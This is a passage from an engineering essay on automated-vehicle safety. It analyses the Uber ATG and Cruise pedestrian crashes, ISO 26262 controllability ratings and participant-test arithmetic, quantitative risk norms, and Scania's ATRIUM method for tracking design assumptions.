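With J = 5 and t = 1.2, this is 3.6 metres per second, or about 8 mph. The car was doing about 43 mph when the software registered the emergency, and was already slowing slightly for a right turn. If the brakes had responded without lag and stayed within the limit of 7 metres per second squared, the car's speed 1.2 seconds later, when it actually hit Herzberg, would have been roughly as follows.

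| Response once the software registered the emergency | Speed 1.2 seconds later |
|---|---|
| One-second delay, then gradual slowing (what happened) | 39 mph |
| Immediate braking within the software's limits | 32 mph |
| Immediate braking, building up four times as fast | 26 mph |

A braking car would also have reached her slightly later, so its speed at impact would have been somewhat lower still. After the collision, ATG removed the delay, raised the build-up limit to 20 metres per second cubed, and allowed the car to brake hard even when braking could only make an impact less severe. A reviewer who examined only the delay would have found only about half of the possible reduction in speed.

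The pause's other purpose, giving the operator time to act, could also have been checked against published figures. In its analysis of the San Francisco collision, published by Cruise (2024), the engineering firm Exponent cites average response times of 1.1 to 1.6 seconds for attentive drivers who expect a hazard, and 2 to 3 seconds for an unexpected hazard at night. ATG's pause lasted one second and began without an alert, so an operator could use it only if they had already noticed the danger.

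### The car maker's braking and the human operator

The Volvo came with its own collision warning and automatic emergency braking, which could detect pedestrians and cyclists. Both switched off whenever ATG's system was driving. Volvo and ATG said this was because the two sets of radars used the same frequencies and might interfere with each other, and because the brake module had no way to prioritize conflicting commands.

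Volvo later simulated how its system would have responded to 20 variations of Herzberg's movement. The car avoided her in 17 and hit her at less than 10 mph in the other three. The simulation assumed ideal sensors, and Volvo had an interest in the result, but a British research centre got similar results on a closed course with a dummy pushing a bicycle. The conflict was also solvable. After the collision, ATG moved its radars to another frequency and worked with Volvo on which system should take priority.

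NTSB pointed out that ATG's software offered less protection in some respects than the Volvo's automatic emergency braking, which ATG had switched off. That made switching it off harder to defend, and the operator had to compensate for the missing protection.

ATG relied on an attentive operator to recognise a hazard and take control in time. NTSB calculated that an attentive person would have had two to four seconds to notice Herzberg and respond. The operator in Tempe was streaming a television programme on her phone. She spent 34% of the time the car was moving looking down towards where she had put it, once for 26.5 seconds without a break. She looked down again about six seconds before the impact and up about one second before it.

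The NTSB named the operator's failure to monitor the road as the probable cause, and listed ATG's poor risk assessment and weak supervision of operators among the contributing factors. These findings are compatible, because she broke a clear company rule and ATG had arranged its tests so that almost nothing else could prevent a death if an operator broke it.

This assumption had the most evidence against it before the collision. Research in aviation, shipping and industrial control had shown that people monitor automation poorly and are worse at detecting failures when failures are rare. The operator would therefore become a weaker safeguard as ATG's software improved. ATG itself had also caught 18 operators breaking its phone policy between April 2017 and February 2018, even though it only occasionally reviewed footage from the cameras inside the cars.

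Despite this, ATG reduced the crew from two people to one in the autumn of 2017. A new tablet had simplified the second person's job of recording unusual events, and ATG could run more cars with one operator in each. On paper, the change removed a clerical task, but it also removed the only other person who might have seen Herzberg or told the operator to put the phone away.

ATG stopped testing the day after the collision and closed its Tempe operation in May 2018. It resumed testing that December on a one-mile loop in Pittsburgh, at no more than 25 mph, with two people in each car and a camera that sounded a chime when the driver looked away. In December 2020 Uber agreed to sell the division to Aurora, whose trucks now use warning beacons.

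### San Francisco, 2 October 2023

The Cruise taxi, with nobody on board, was waiting at a red light beside a Nissan with a human driver. After the light turned green, a woman entered the crosswalk on the far side of the junction against a "Do Not Walk" signal. She crossed the taxi's lane and stopped in the Nissan's lane, where oncoming traffic blocked her way.

Exponent reconstructed the sequence of events for Cruise. *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash* (Koopman, 2024) combines Exponent's timings with those in the accompanying report by the law firm Quinn Emanuel.

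| Seconds before (−) or after (+) the taxi hit her | Event |
|---|---|
| −5.3 | She leaves the taxi's lane |
| −2.9 | The Nissan hits her at 21.7 mph |
| −0.78 | She lands in the taxi's lane, about 21 feet ahead of it |
| −0.25 | The taxi's software commands braking and steering |
| 0 | The taxi hits her at 18.6 mph |
| +1.78 | The taxi stops with her underneath |
| +1.83 | It starts moving again to pull over |
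| +5.8 | It detects abnormal wheel rotation and begins another stop |
| +8.8 | It comes to rest |

During the second movement the taxi dragged her about 20 feet at up to 7.7 mph. It might have continued for up to 100 feet if the wheel sensors had not detected a problem. She survived with severe injuries.

Before the Nissan hit the pedestrian, the taxi's software had correctly tracked them both, and their predicted paths were consistent with a collision. But the software checked only whether either would enter the taxi's path, not whether they might hit each other or whether she might then be thrown into the taxi's lane. The implied assumption is that other road users matter only if their own movements bring them into the vehicle's path.

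Exponent concluded that the taxi might not have been able to avoid her even if it had reacted to the Nissan's impact, and that a reasonable human driver probably could not have avoided her. The first conclusion is hard to reconcile with Exponent's calculation that a brake command 0.78 seconds before contact, more than two seconds after the Nissan hit her, would have prevented the collision. The conclusion about human drivers is more convincing, because people need longer to respond and some would not have seen the first impact.

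### How a frontal impact became a side impact

After a collision, Cruise's software either kept the car where it was or pulled it over, depending partly on where the car had been hit. It inferred the point of impact from the tracked object's position just before contact. The woman was lying so close to the front of the car that the bodywork hid most of her from the lidar sensors, which detected only one raised leg, bent towards the neighbouring lane. The software therefore placed her beside the car, recorded a side impact and selected the less severe response, which was to pull over and stop in the outermost lane.

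The taxi was already in the outermost lane. If its map had been correct, it would have met that requirement where it first stopped. But the map had the edge of the lane in the wrong place, so the software searched for somewhere else to stop.

Exponent found no evidence of a hardware failure or software fault that could have contributed. The sensors and software worked as designed and still produced a dangerous result, which is the kind of hazard ISO 21448 covers.

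The software had lost track of what the taxi had hit, but this did not matter because, after any collision, it treated everything other than a motor vehicle or similarly large object as a possible pedestrian. This sensible precaution means Cruise's engineers had already considered what would happen if a classification was wrong. The design had no equivalent precaution for an error about the object's position. Exponent's account also implies that the design allowed the taxi to drive on after a side impact with someone the software was treating as a pedestrian.

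### The belief that pulling over is safe

Cruise's *Equipment Recall Report* (2023) says the manoeuvre after a collision was meant to minimise "safety risks and other disruption". Exponent describes the manoeuvre's purpose as reaching a minimal risk condition away from moving traffic. Koopman's *Lessons from the Cruise Robotaxi Pedestrian Dragging Mishap* (2024) suggests that criticism of robotaxis for blocking lanes may also have influenced the design, but the published reports do not confirm this inference.

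The assumption that a stopped car is safer out of traffic is usually correct. A car in a live lane is a hazard to the drivers behind it, as the earlier cases of trucks and automated cars showed. But the assumption covers only danger from other traffic, and once a car has hit a pedestrian, its own movement may be the greater danger.

A team could have compared these dangers before any accident. Let p be the probability that a person is trapped under or against the car, and D the harm of dragging them. Let q be the probability that another vehicle hits the car while it waits, and C the harm of that collision. If pulling over would avoid the second danger completely, the car should still stay where it is when:

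p × D > q × C

Suppose, for illustration, that someone is trapped after one in 100 side impacts with a pedestrian, and that another vehicle hits a stopped car in one of every 1,000 one-minute stops on a city street. If the two harms are similar, the expected harm from driving on is about ten times that from staying stopped. On a fast motorway, the chance of being hit while stopped would be higher and the answer might change, so the team would need a separate answer for each type of road.

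Koopman argues that the car should have waited for confirmation from Cruise's remote staff before moving off. The wait could have been short, since the staff, who were in Arizona, connected within about five seconds of the impact, when the car was already pulling over. Waiting would have been much safer than moving off after a twentieth of a second, but it relies on the same assumption as in the San Francisco power cut, that somebody will be free to answer. The staff would also have needed a camera view of the woman. Her feet and lower legs were visible in the left side camera throughout, but the first clip the staff received covered only the initial collision.

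California suspended Cruise's driverless permits on 24 October, accusing the company of failing to disclose the dragging. Cruise paused its driverless fleet two days later and then recalled the collision software in 950 vehicles. It told regulators that the taxi would have stayed still with the new version. By January 2024 the US Justice Department and the Securities and Exchange Commission were also investigating, according to Axios' *Cruise "deeply remorseful" after scathing report on robotaxi pedestrian incident* (2024). Cruise resumed driving with human supervisors in May, but General Motors stopped funding the robotaxi programme in December 2024.

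### The problem of hindsight

An engineer from either company could object that this way of analyzing accidents is unfair. An automated vehicle depends on a very large number of assumptions, and most of them hold. Investigators start from the injury and work back to the assumption that failed, whose weakness then seems obvious to them. They don't write reports on assumptions that looked just as doubtful but never caused any trouble.

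The San Francisco case partly supports this objection. The taxi's software correctly predicted that the woman would leave its lane before it arrived. For the taxi to then drag her, she had to be thrown back into the lane and land at a place where the map was wrong, with little more than a leg visible to the sensors. According to Koopman, Cruise staff called the scenario "unrealistic" and an "insane hypothetical". He replies that a car knocking a pedestrian into another lane is quite foreseeable.

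Cruise estimated that this problem could cause another collision with a risk of serious injury once in every 10 to 100 million miles. If the company had driven all of its little over five million miles with this software, the chance of at least one such collision would have been between about 5% and 39%, so a clean test record would have been weak evidence that the problem was absent. But 950 taxis each driving 100 miles a day would cover 10 million miles in three and a half months and 100 million in about three years. A collision too rare to find by testing could still be expected in service, which is a reason to look for its cause by analysing the design.

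A review that catches dangerous assumptions will also flag harmless ones, which adds work. In a hypothetical design with 1,000 assumptions, ten are dangerous. If reviewers flag eight of those ten and a tenth of the other 990, they have to investigate 107 assumptions to find the eight dangerous ones. A company with ATG's thousand employees may be able to do this, but it is harder than it looks in an accident report.

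Correcting a failed assumption can also create a new hazard. ATG reported no increase in false alarms after it removed the one-second delay, but it was then testing at 25 mph, so the result may not apply at 45 mph. Cruise, by contrast, had a problem with unexpected braking in 2024. Its *Equipment Recall Report* (2024) covers 1,194 vehicles with software from before the May restart, and its *Part 573 Safety Recall Report* for the same recall warns that such braking could lead to a rear-end collision when another road user follows closely.

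A fairer test is what the engineers could have known before the accident. ATG's reliance on the operator fails this test badly, because the company had reason to doubt it from research and its own disciplinary records. Its treatment of people who cross away from a crosswalk also fails, because its operators encountered them routinely. The case against the one-second delay is weaker because false alarms were a real danger. The delay became hard to justify mainly because ATG had also limited the braking, switched off Volvo's system and removed the second operator.

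Nobody at Cruise could reasonably have been expected to predict the raised leg or that particular map error, but they only needed to ask how sure the car must be about where a person is before it moves again after hitting them. Exponent reviewed Cruise documents that set out the intent and justification for where the company's cars were allowed to pull over, but the published version leaves out their content. It is therefore not known whether anyone at Cruise had asked that question or what the answer was.

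## Rating controllability by judgement and by experiment

A team needs a reliable estimate of how other people will react. Under ISO 26262, it expresses this estimate as a controllability class, which teams usually settle on by discussion. In the University of York's *Controllability in a highly automated driving context* (2020), functional safety engineer Helen Monkhouse recalls many lively debates with colleagues about how likely a driver was to control a given situation.

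### Three groups of experts and two hazards

Khastgir, Birrell and colleagues (2017), in *Towards increased reliability by objectification of Hazard Analysis and Risk Assessment (HARA)*, tested whether such debates lead different groups to the same result. Twelve people with experience of automotive safety assessments, eight of whom had taken part in committee discussions on ISO 26262, formed three groups. The groups rated two hazardous events for a driverless pod with a top speed of 25 km/h and no steering wheel or pedals. In the first event the pod runs into a pedestrian or cyclist, and in the second it brakes when it should not.

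Each group rated both events four times, in 25-minute rounds. The organisers reshuffled the groups after the first and third rounds, and handed out rules for rating severity and controllability after the second.

| Round | Pod runs into someone | Pod brakes unintentionally |
|---|---|---|
| 1, no rules | A, B and C | QM, A and B |
| 2, no rules | QM, C and C | QM, A and A |
| 3, with rules | Three different results, up to two levels apart | Three different results, up to two levels apart |
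| 4, with rules | Still up to two levels apart | A, A and A |

In the second round, two groups wanted the second most demanding level for the first event, while the third thought ordinary quality management would be enough.

The rules for controllability were a table that gave the experts a class based on how hard the pod could brake, how fast it was travelling, how far away the obstacle was and how many seconds remained before the collision. Khastgir and colleagues expected the table to bring the groups' ratings closer together, but the spread of controllability ratings grew for both events.

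In the one case of full agreement, the three groups all assigned ASIL A to unintended braking in the last round, but they based it on different ratings. Two groups rated the severity S1 and the third rated it S2, so they must also have differed on exposure or controllability to arrive at the same ASIL.

The groups' explanations are more useful than their ratings. Each group had made different assumptions about the pod and the hazard before applying the rules. The organisers had also left the type of collision out of the rules to save time, so the experts supplied their own. Two groups that choose different classes may therefore agree about how people react but have different accidents in mind. A team can easily remove that part of the disagreement by writing the speed, distance and type of collision next to each rating.

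The experiment shows that experienced people's ratings can differ by two or three levels, but it is too small to show how often this happens. The groups shared members from round to round, and everyone used the rules in the last two rounds, so the experiment cannot separate the effect of the rules from that of practice. Participants also had less information than a real project team. Khastgir and colleagues planned to hold more workshops with revised rules until the ratings fully converged.

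But convergence would not make the ratings correct, because some of the rules give results that look wrong. Under one rule, when an obstacle is less than six metres and less than a second away, a pod travelling below 11 km/h is rated C2, while a faster pod, at 11 to 16 km/h, is rated C1, the class for easier control. Elsewhere in the table, a slow pod is rated harder to control when there is more time before the collision. The rules also focus on the pod's ability to brake or change course, whereas ISO's definition of controllability concerns what people can do.

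Judgement has a better record for ordinary cars. *Conceptualising automated driving shared control hazard causes* (Monkhouse, 2022) describes an earlier project, CAST, in which controllability ratings made at a desk correlated with results from vehicle simulations. One likely reason is that engineers who rate a fault in an ordinary car have driven one for years, but few have followed a driverless vehicle.

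### A driverless vehicle on the hard shoulder

Companies rarely publish their hazard analyses, so outsiders seldom see how a team justifies a class. The German project aFAS is an exception. Its partners, led by the truck maker MAN, developed an unmanned protective vehicle that follows a road-works vehicle along the motorway hard shoulder at up to 12 km/h. *Hazard Analysis and Risk Assessment for an Automated Unmanned Protective Vehicle* (Stolte, Bagschik and colleagues, 2017) contains the complete analysis. These are four of its hazardous events, all with exposure E4.

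| What the vehicle does | Severity | Controllability and the team's reason | ASIL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drifts slowly into the right lane, into a column of trucks | S2 | C2: the truck in front hides it, but following drivers can normally react | B |
| Drifts slowly into the right lane, into car traffic | S3 | C1: drivers can easily see it and react | B |
| Steers sharply across the motorway | S3 | C3: difficult for other drivers to control | D |
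| Drives partly in the right lane, otherwise under control, as cars approach | S3 | C0: its warning device is on and it steers predictably | QM |

The reasons are sensible. At a slow drift of about 0.4 metres per second, the vehicle takes two and a half seconds to move one metre into the lane. A car at 130 km/h covers 90 metres in that time, which gives an alert driver a fair chance to brake or move over. But the severity and controllability ratings came entirely from the experts' judgement. The C0 rating also relies heavily on the warning device, and the dispute over beacons on stopped trucks shows how hard it is to demonstrate the effect of such a device. If C1 were the right class, the last event would need ASIL B instead of QM.

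The project also used controllability to change the design. At first, the hazard of leaving the hard shoulder required ASIL D for the sensors, the driving software and the actuators. The team then added a limit on the steering angle. The limit must meet ASIL D, but if it works, the vehicle can only drift slowly, and the requirement to stay on the hard shoulder falls to ASIL B. According to Monkhouse, using controllability in this way is typical, because engineers can seldom change how severe an accident is or how often a situation arises. The lower level for the sensing software depends on the belief that other drivers will cope with a slow drift.

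Even careful teams can rate similar hazards inconsistently. In one event, a fault switches the vehicle to manual mode with nobody at the wheel, and it drifts into a column of trucks. In another, a display shows the wrong operating mode, with the same consequence. The team justified both controllability ratings with the same reason, word for word, but chose C2 for the first and C1 for the second. When the display fault led to a collision with cars, the team rated severity S2, although it had rated similar collisions S3 for the same stated reason. The display therefore needs only ASIL A, whereas the ratings used elsewhere would have required ASIL B. The team may have had reasons for these differences, but Stolte and colleagues do not record any.

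A few entries include figures, which makes them much easier to check. When a person drives the vehicle to the road works at up to 90 km/h, a fault could make it brake at 4 m/s² (rated C2) or as hard as it can (rated C3). The team assumed that the next driver is 35 metres behind, reacts after 1.5 seconds and brakes at 6 m/s². If both vehicles are travelling at 90 km/h and the one in front brakes at 4 m/s², the driver behind stops with more than 20 metres to spare, but the vehicles collide if the one in front brakes harder than about 5.7 m/s².

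In the same figures, any driver at least 14 metres behind avoids the collision at the gentler braking. The C2 rating therefore depends on how many drivers follow more closely than that or react more slowly than assumed, which the team would need to find out. A roadside camera could measure following distances for thousands of vehicles in a day.

### Testing with people

Reaction times are harder to observe from the roadside, so developers test people. The usual rule comes from a 2009 European code of practice for driver-assistance systems. If 20 unsuspecting participants experience the fault and all 20 cope, that is sufficient for C2.

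The arithmetic behind the rule is short. Let p be the true share of people who would cope. If the participants are a random sample and react independently, the probability that all n of them cope is:

P(all cope) = pⁿ

The lower 95% confidence bound is the value of p at which such a clean result would have a probability of only 5%:

p = 0.05^(1/n)

For n = 20, this gives 0.861, which the rule rounds down to 85%. To find how many participants a given share requires, the equation can be turned round:

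n = ln(0.05) / ln(p)

| Participants, all of whom cope | Share supported with 95% confidence |
|---|---|
| 20 | 86% |
| 29 | 90% |
| 59 | 95% |
| 299 | 99% |

Twenty successes are therefore not enough to show that at least 90% of people could cope, which is the threshold for C2. If exactly 90% could cope, a test with 20 participants would still have no failures about one time in eight. For 95% confidence, a team needs 29 participants with no failures for C2 and 299 for C1. If one participant fails, those numbers rise to 46 and 473.

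Good designs also often fail small tests. If 95% of people can cope, which is well within C2, at least one of 20 participants will fail to cope in nearly two tests out of three. The developer may then be tempted to look for a reason to exclude that participant, or to repeat the test until it succeeds. Either would invalidate the calculation, so the team should decide before the test what counts as coping and which results it may exclude.

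Each participant can be surprised only once, because someone who has just seen a truck swerve will expect it to happen again. An experiment with 299 surprise trials therefore needs 299 participants. A team that wants separate results for day and night, or for car and truck drivers, must recruit 299 people for each combination.

The participants must also resemble the people on the road. This is a serious difficulty for C1, because the rating concerns the worst 1% of drivers, and people who are drowsy or drunk are unlikely to volunteer for a study. Three hundred rested volunteers could all cope even if well under 99% of drivers on the motorway at night would do so.

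In a simulator, researchers can make a protective vehicle drift into a participant's lane at exactly 0.4 metres per second, then repeat the event with only the speed of the drift changed. Nobody gets hurt if the participant fails to react. But the participant knows that a collision would be harmless, and the picture may make a distant vehicle easier or harder to notice than it would be on a real road. A test track provides real brakes, distances and darkness, but researchers must use soft targets or leave large safety margins. In both settings, participants expect something to happen because they have agreed to take part in an experiment.

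Comparisons are therefore more trustworthy than absolute figures. If drivers in a simulator avoid a slow drift much more often than a fast one, the same is probably true on the motorway. A figure of 97% in the simulator is much less certain to hold on the road, but the controllability classes depend on the absolute figure.

Tests in traffic avoid some of these problems. *Evaluation of simulated Level 2 hands-free driving in real traffic*, by Witt, Raisch and colleagues, describes how BMW researchers took this approach with users of a hands-free driving system. But the motorist behind a driverless truck, unlike those users, has not agreed to take part. No responsible developer would make a truck swerve at strangers to measure how many avoid a collision, so on public roads researchers can observe only harmless versions of the event, such as a truck parked on the shoulder.

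The successor to the 2009 code, *Code of Practice for the Development of Automated Driving Functions* (Cao, Griffon and colleagues, 2021), does little to fill this gap. It extends the work to Levels 3 and 4 but focuses on passenger cars that normally have a steering wheel, pedals and a driver who can take over.

Shinde and colleagues propose using their measure of predictability to study an easier question, which is whether observers can tell in time what an automated vehicle is about to do. They would test pedestrians, cyclists, car drivers and professional truck drivers separately. Researchers could show recorded clips to hundreds of people at little cost and no risk. A poor result would be a strong reason to doubt a rating of C1, but a good one would not establish a controllability class, because a driver may foresee a collision and still be too close to avoid it.

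### Ratings inherited from a vehicle with a driver

The ratings discussed so far are those a team makes for its own system. But many automated vehicles are adapted from ordinary ones, whose brakes, steering and engine already have ratings that assume a driver.

Koopman, Kane and Black (2019), in *The Implicit Controllability Pitfall for autonomous system safety*, warn against carrying controllability ratings over to driverless vehicles. Without a driver, the automation must handle every fault that the car maker expected a driver to handle, or the original safety argument no longer holds. Their examples include pressing the brake pedal much harder after a loss of power assistance, keeping control after a tyre bursts, and steering to a stop in whatever light is available when the headlights fail.

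Suppose a car maker rated a loss of brake assistance S3, E4 and C1, because almost every driver would press the pedal harder, and so arrived at ASIL B. If the ADS can't apply the extra force and nobody else can prevent the collision, the controllability class becomes C3 and the same component should have met ASIL D.

A company that adds automation to another company's vehicle, as Uber's ATG did with its Volvos, may never see the analysis behind these ratings. Koopman and colleagues recommend obtaining it or working it out from the design. If neither is possible, the company should systematically analyse how each vehicle component could fail and assume that every defect reported in comparable production cars could occur in its own. Such defects have included unintended acceleration, delayed braking and a drivetrain that reported the opposite of the car's actual direction. This is laborious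 but practical, since the defects are known to have occurred, so nobody has to estimate whether they are plausible.

A numerical limit can also depend on the driver's response. Monkhouse gives the example of an engine controller that must not let acceleration exceed the driver's request by more than 1.5 metres per second squared for longer than one second. Engineers can tolerate an error of that size because the driver will ease off the pedal or brake. An ADS might correct it faster than a person could, but only if someone has told its designers that the engine may behave this way and that their system must now correct it.

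More broadly, Monkhouse criticises the risk model behind ISO 26262 for assuming that the driver is responsible for the vehicle, that the driver is constantly aware of what is happening, and that a faulty system can usually just switch off. More automation undermines all three assumptions and could invalidate the model. Monkhouse still considers controllability relevant at Levels 1 to 4, as a task shared between person and machine, but not at Level 5, where the vehicle has complete control.

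The thesis is mainly about drivers and the automation they use. This last point applies more to drivers than to other road users, who could still prevent a collision with a Level 5 truck. Without a driver, the class of reactions that engineers know most about disappears.

### Rating C3 throughout

A developer could avoid most of these difficulties by rating every event C3, as NHTSA's analysts did for lane centring at the highest automation levels. This needs no test participants or debate, and it cannot overstate how controllable an event is.

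The ASIL table has 12 combinations of severity (S1 to S3) and exposure (E1 to E4). Three of them lead to an ASIL when controllability is rated C1, six when it is rated C2, and nine when it is rated C3. Applying C3 to every event in the aFAS analysis that could cause injury would change several of the project's safety goals.

| Safety goal | Published ASIL | ASIL with C3 throughout |
|---|---|---|
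| Stay on the hard shoulder | B | D |
| Stop when the vehicle leaves its permitted tolerances | QM | D |
| Display the operating mode correctly | A | C |
| Detect obstacles and stop | QM | A |

The sensors that find the edge of the hard shoulder would again need ASIL D, which the team had worked to avoid. Khastgir and colleagues point out that higher levels involve extra work, such as systematically comparing the software with the model it came from, which ISO highly recommends from ASIL C upwards. If perception software is too complex for ASIL D, the developer would have to drop the function or find a redundant design that satisfies the decomposition rules.

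A blanket C3 rating also removes a reason to make failures easier for other people to handle. The aFAS steering limit gives motorists more time to react, but under this policy it would not have lowered any controllability rating. A team might still add the limit because a slower drift is better, but doing so would not relax any other safety requirement.

A hazard rating that uses C3 can still depend on assumptions about other drivers. For the rear-end collision at up to 90 km/h, Stolte and colleagues report a severity of S2, assuming that people in the following vehicle wear seat belts and that its driver brakes instinctively, which reduces the impact speed. The driver's assumed reaction lowers the severity rating and therefore the ASIL. A team that adopts C3 as a precaution should check its severity ratings for the same assumption.

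### A limit on accidents instead of a rating

A group of Swedish researchers and engineers would replace the ratings altogether. Warg, Johansson and colleagues (2020), in *The Quantitative Risk Norm*, propose that a developer first set a maximum frequency for each level of harm, from frightening someone to killing them. The developer then divides all possible incidents into types, such as a collision with a pedestrian or cyclist at less than 10 km/h, and gives each type a share of the permitted total. For every level of harm j, the contributions of all incident types k must stay within the limit:

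Σₖ f(j,k) ≤ f(acceptable, j)

In their illustration, 70% of the low-speed collisions cause light injuries and 30% cause moderate ones. If the developer allows 20 such collisions per 100 million hours, these collisions account for 14 of the permitted light injuries and 6 of the permitted moderate ones. If the limit for moderate injuries is 10, all other types of incident together may cause no more than 4 moderate injuries.

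Warg and colleagues' main reason for the proposal, ahead of controllability, is that an ADS can meet a practically endless number of situations and influences which ones it meets. For a human driver, brakes that suddenly deliver only 4 metres per second squared are a hazard, but an ADS that detects the loss can slow down and keep a greater distance, so that it rarely needs to brake harder than that. A fixed exposure rating cannot reflect this adjustment. They accept that an analysis like the one for aFAS may work for such a simple vehicle, but doubt that the method would scale to more advanced systems.

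Other people's reactions still matter under this scheme, as part of the accident frequency. For a driverless truck that sometimes brakes fully for no reason, the rate of rear-end collisions is roughly:

Collisions per hour = b × v × (1 − c)

Here b is the number of false braking events per hour, v the share of them with a vehicle close behind, and c the share of following drivers who avoid a collision. Suppose the limit is one collision in 10 million hours and a vehicle is close behind in half of these events. If 99% of following drivers avoid a collision, the truck may brake falsely at most once in 50,000 hours. If only 90% do, it may brake falsely at most once in 500,000 hours.

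The developer still has to know c, and a test with 20 participants is no more informative than before. But the effect of an error is now visible and proportionate. A fall from 98% to 91% changes nothing in the ASIL table, because both values are C2, but in the formula it more than quadruples the number of collisions. A fall from 91% to 89% adds a level in the table but increases the number of collisions in the formula by about a fifth. A developer can also update the figure when better data arrive, without having to argue again about which class applies.

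The drawback is that the developer must estimate very low frequencies and support them with evidence, which takes an enormous amount of driving unless the calculation can rely on independent components. Some incidents are also hard to count, such as a crash between two other cars that swerved to avoid the truck. Somebody must also choose the limits, and Warg and colleagues leave the figures open. They expect controversy over a document that states how many people a vehicle may injure or kill per hour of operation, but reply that the existing integrity levels already imply such numbers.

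## Recording architects' assumptions at Scania

A developer can set a limit on rear-end collisions without knowing how many following drivers will avoid one. Architects must still choose the brakes, sensors and computers, often years before that figure is available. *ATRIUM* (Mohan, Roos and colleagues, 2017), short for "architectural refinement using uncertainty management", describes a process that lets architects proceed in the meantime and records what each decision depends on. KTH and Scania developed the process together, and Per Roos and his co-author Johan Svahn worked at Scania.

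The team had first tried the Architecture Tradeoff Analysis Method, an established way of evaluating software architectures, with safety added to the qualities to assess, but the attempt failed. According to Mohan, participants thought the method took far more effort than getting experts to agree. It also needed descriptions of the existing truck that would have taken many specialists from different departments to supply. ATRIUM is less demanding because it lets architects choose a design however they like, as long as they write down what they assumed and why they rejected the alternatives.

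### Where the uncertainty comes from

Some of the uncertainty comes from the requirements, because the people involved are still negotiating what the function should do and where it will operate. Some also comes from the technology. For example, an architect may have to choose a lidar with moving parts that might not last as long as the truck, because lidars without moving parts are not yet mature.

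The existing vehicle is another source of assumptions. One Scania truck from 2013 had about 1,400 functional elements with some 15,000 communication links between them. Parts unrelated to driving can still affect it, for instance a control unit that draws too much power, and worn tyres change how the truck brakes. No architect knows all these parts in detail, and the specialists who know them, whom Mohan calls domain experts, often don't know how the finished truck will use them.

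### From a question to a decision

ATRIUM divides the information about a design into two domains. The uncertain domain holds whatever may change as people learn more. The "perceived certain" domain holds known facts and things the architects have agreed to treat as known. Making an assumption moves an item from the uncertain domain to the perceived certain one, but does not make the item more certain.

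Architects work mainly in the perceived certain domain, while domain experts and safety engineers work in the uncertain domain and try to find out what is true.

1. The architects list the truck's relevant elements and the ways in which each can fail. They analyse every combination of an element and a failure mode separately, for example "forward camera, no picture".
2. For each combination they set a design goal, which is what the truck should do if that failure happens.
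3. They check whether the existing elements can achieve the goal. If not, they write down one or more design alternatives that could.
4. Whenever they lack a fact, they write a question for an expert (a "clarification") and an assumption that serves as the answer for now. They link the assumption to every combination whose analysis uses it.
5. An expert who cannot answer immediately takes the question on as a task, with resources and an agreed date.
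6. After analysing all the combinations, the architects select which alternatives to build and record their reasons. They wait until this point because one alternative may take care of several failures.

Every assumption is labeled valid or invalid. If an expert's answer contradicts an assumption, the architects mark it invalid and add a corrected one. Every combination linked to the old assumption then returns to the list of unfinished work. Nobody deletes an assumption or a question, so years later an engineer can still trace a design choice back to the beliefs behind it.

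The iteration ends when the architects have analysed every combination, made their selection and left no clarification open. A question no longer counts as open once it has become a task, and unfinished tasks go onto a list of risks, so an iteration can end with important questions unanswered. That is reasonable early in a project, but the list protects people only if someone with authority over the schedule reads it.

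The team ends up with a revised architecture, a list of the assumptions under which it is valid and a list of the remaining risks. These fill a gap in ISO 26262, which calls for "preliminary architectural assumptions" but doesn't explain how to produce them. Mohan found only about 40 papers that used the phrase, and none of those he studied explained how the architects had arrived at their assumptions.

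### Ten seconds without the forward camera

In Mohan and colleagues' example, a truck must stay in its lane for ten seconds after its forward camera fails. At 80 km/h it travels about 220 metres in that time. A truck 2.55 metres wide in the middle of a 3.5-metre lane has less than half a metre to spare on each side. If it held a fixed heading on a straight road, an error of an eighth of a degree would take it over the line.

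The truck therefore needs another way to locate the lane. Mohan and colleagues consider four, each of which works only if certain assumptions about the road, the traffic or the equipment hold.

| Design option | What the architects must assume | What could prove it false |
|---|---|---|
| Precise GPS | Reception is good, and the position of the lane is known to within a few decimetres | A tunnel, or lanes that have moved since the survey |
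| Side radars that detect roadside barriers | A continuous barrier runs parallel to the lane | An exit, or a stretch without barriers |
| Following another vehicle | A vehicle is ahead, another sensor can track it, and it will stay in the lane | An empty road, or a leader that turns off |
| Maps with lidar | The map is current, and the lidar can recognise enough landmarks | Road works, snow or open country |

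All four options also assume that the truck detects the camera failure immediately and that ten seconds is long enough for the response, which in a Level 3 truck might be a driver taking over. If drivers need 20 seconds, the architects must re-examine all four options, even if everything in the table is true. It therefore makes sense to check a shared assumption like this one first.

Suppose the architects choose the side radars and assume that barriers line the whole route. If the truck doesn't already have these radars, they count as new elements, and the architects must add the radars' failures to the list. If an expert later finds that a fifth of the route has no barrier, the architects mark the assumption invalid and reopen the case of the failed camera and any other case that relied on barriers, such as a failed GPS receiver.

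The architects still have a record of the options they rejected and why. They might decide to use barriers where they exist and follow another vehicle elsewhere. But this adds the assumption that there is traffic wherever barriers are missing, and a quiet rural road may well have neither.

### The case study at Scania

Mohan and colleagues applied ATRIUM to a Level 3 function at Scania, where the goal was to make an existing system withstand any single failure. They examined about 25 elements and 80 combinations of element and failure. In nine combinations, the truck could not do what the architects wanted, so the architects had to propose design alternatives. The other 71 or so needed no new design, provided the assumptions behind them were correct.

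The design goals covered more than stopping the truck. According to Mohan, the suitable minimal risk condition depended on the truck's speed and position on the road, what still worked, and whether the driver could take over. The architects broke these goals into shared steps that they could reuse for different failures.

The team wrote about 40 clarifications. About 30% of the clarifications and tasks ended with the architects marking an assumption invalid. This figure measures how often experienced architects were wrong on points they had chosen to ask about. If a design option depends on three such assumptions, and each has an independent 30% chance of being wrong, all three will hold about one time in three. The figure does not cover assumptions that seemed too obvious to question, which may be wrong more or less often.

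Mohan reports that the results were of higher quality than those of Scania's earlier methods and of a control group, which came from a sister organisation and worked on the same function. Few studies of design processes have a control group. But the two groups may have differed in experience or in how well they knew the truck, so the comparison cannot show how much of the improvement came from ATRIUM.

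By 2018 Scania had integrated a prototype tool for managing the records into its tool chain, and Mohan described the methodology as a standard way of working there. In the joint research project's final report, *Architecture and Safety for Autonomous Heavy Vehicles*, Svahn (2019) wrote that Scania had applied ATRIUM successfully and would use the project's methods in further work. Svahn also wrote that architects must gradually replace their early assumptions with facts, but did not report how many they had replaced.

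### Facts from the brake system's fault list

A truck maker already keeps a diagnostic specification for each electronic subsystem, which lists the checks that the software runs to detect faults. It gives the conditions that trigger each check, the trouble code that the software stores for the workshop and any warning lamp that comes on. In *A Method towards the Systematic Architecting of Functionally Safe Automated Driving*, Mohan, Törngren and Behere (2017) use these lists to find where the designers relied on a human driver.

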